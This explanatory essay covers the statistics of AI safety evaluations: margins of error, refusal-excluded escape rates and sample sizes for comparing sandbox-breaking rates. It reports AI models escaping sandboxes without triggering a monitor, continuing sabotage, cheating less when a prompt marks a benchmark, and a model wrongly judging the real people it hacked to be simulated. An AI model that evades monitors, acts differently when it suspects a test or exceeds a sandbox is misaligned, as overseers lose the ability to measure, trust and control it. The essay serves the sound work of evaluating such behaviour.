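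Executive summaries often replace numbers with words. The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's election integrity results as slightly lower than those of Opus 5 but "within the margin of error", without giving the rates or the margin. It also describes the rate of harmless responses to single requests as slightly lower, mainly because of requests about illegal substances, but mentions no margin. A result for one topic is based on only some of the prompts, so its margin is probably wider than the overall rate's.

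Government institutes sometimes report only a ratio of failure rates or a count of zero failures. AISI found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.6, and cautioned that it had tested a limited number of scenarios. If one model failed in 10 of 100 runs and another in 5 of 100, the first rate would also be twice the second, but the 95% interval for the difference would extend from −2 to +12 percentage points. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed sabotage of research in four models. By the 3/n rule, the failure rates that this result can rule out depend on the number of runs.

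Which runs are counted can matter more than the error bar. In another AISI test, researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only the models' actions. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped from the weakest sandbox without an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

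Those percentages exclude runs in which the model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. An earlier model that never refused could have had almost the same overall rate. The 45% figure is more relevant for someone who can keep asking until the model agrees, and the 16% figure for someone who asks once.

### Telling 3.1% from 3.3%

In November 2026, Anthropic published results from a deliberately weakened sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

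Suppose the true rates really are 3.1% and 3.3%, and each model gets its own randomly drawn scenarios, once each. The number of scenarios per model that gives an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference is about

n = 7.85 × (0.031 × 0.969 + 0.033 × 0.967) / 0.002²

or 122,000. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)² before rounding, where 1.96 sets the significance level at 5% and 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80%. With 1,000 scenarios per model, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −1.7 to +1.3 points.

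Giving both models the same scenarios helps, because scenarios on which they do equally well add no noise to the comparison. If both models fail on the same 1.6% of scenarios, about half of each model's failures, the number of scenarios needed falls to about 63,000, which is still far more than a developer is likely to write.

About two dozen scenarios per model would be enough to tell 3.1% from 39%. The large improvement over Mythos 5 therefore supports the headline of *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026), as long as the comparison is with that older model. Ranking Mythos 5.2 above Opus 5.5 would require much stronger evidence.

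A developer may not need to rank the two models. If a difference of less than one percentage point wouldn't affect any decision, it is enough for the interval for the difference to lie within one point of zero. With measured rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, about 3,700 separate scenarios per model would give an interval from −1.0 to +0.6 points.

### When the model recognises the test

All these calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of pre-release test runs, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

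Suppose a model recognises 96% of test prompts as tests and never fails on them, but fails 5% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test. If it never suspects a test in ordinary use, the target rate is 5%, while the measured rate averages 0.2%. Increasing the number of prompts from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces the standard error from about 0.14 to 0.014 percentage points, but the estimate is still 4.8 points too low on average. New wordings, seeds and temperatures don't help if the model recognises every version as a test, because the same error affects them all.

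Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this kind of error with a medical example. If researchers compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, adding patients will make the result more precise but won't make the comparison fair.

A model can wonder whether it is in a test and then act as it would have anyway, so the 96% doesn't measure the size of the error. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower measure from Anthropic. Investigators examined the model's internal activity in automated behaviour tests, and a judge model scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. It had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate the size or direction of the effect on behaviour.

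One small experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), measured how often models cheated in an environment that tempts them to, with and without an opening line stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but cheating by Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. Mythos 5.2 may react similarly to Fable 5.2 because, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

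In this experiment, peralice tested only one change to the prompt, chosen as the most telling of those in an earlier post, and calls the work very tentative. The 34% can't be taken as the rate in ordinary use, because the model may have suspected a test even without the extra line.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, reran versions of the hacking challenge in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. The people in the original incident were real, which is a reason not to discard such runs as artefacts of the test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating the behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

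Records of ordinary use can provide a check that doesn't depend on a staged test. Anthropic reported one kind of unwanted action by an earlier model in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Because this rate is per completion, up to 1% of tasks could include such an action if each task takes 100 completions. The figure also leaves out anything the monitor missed.
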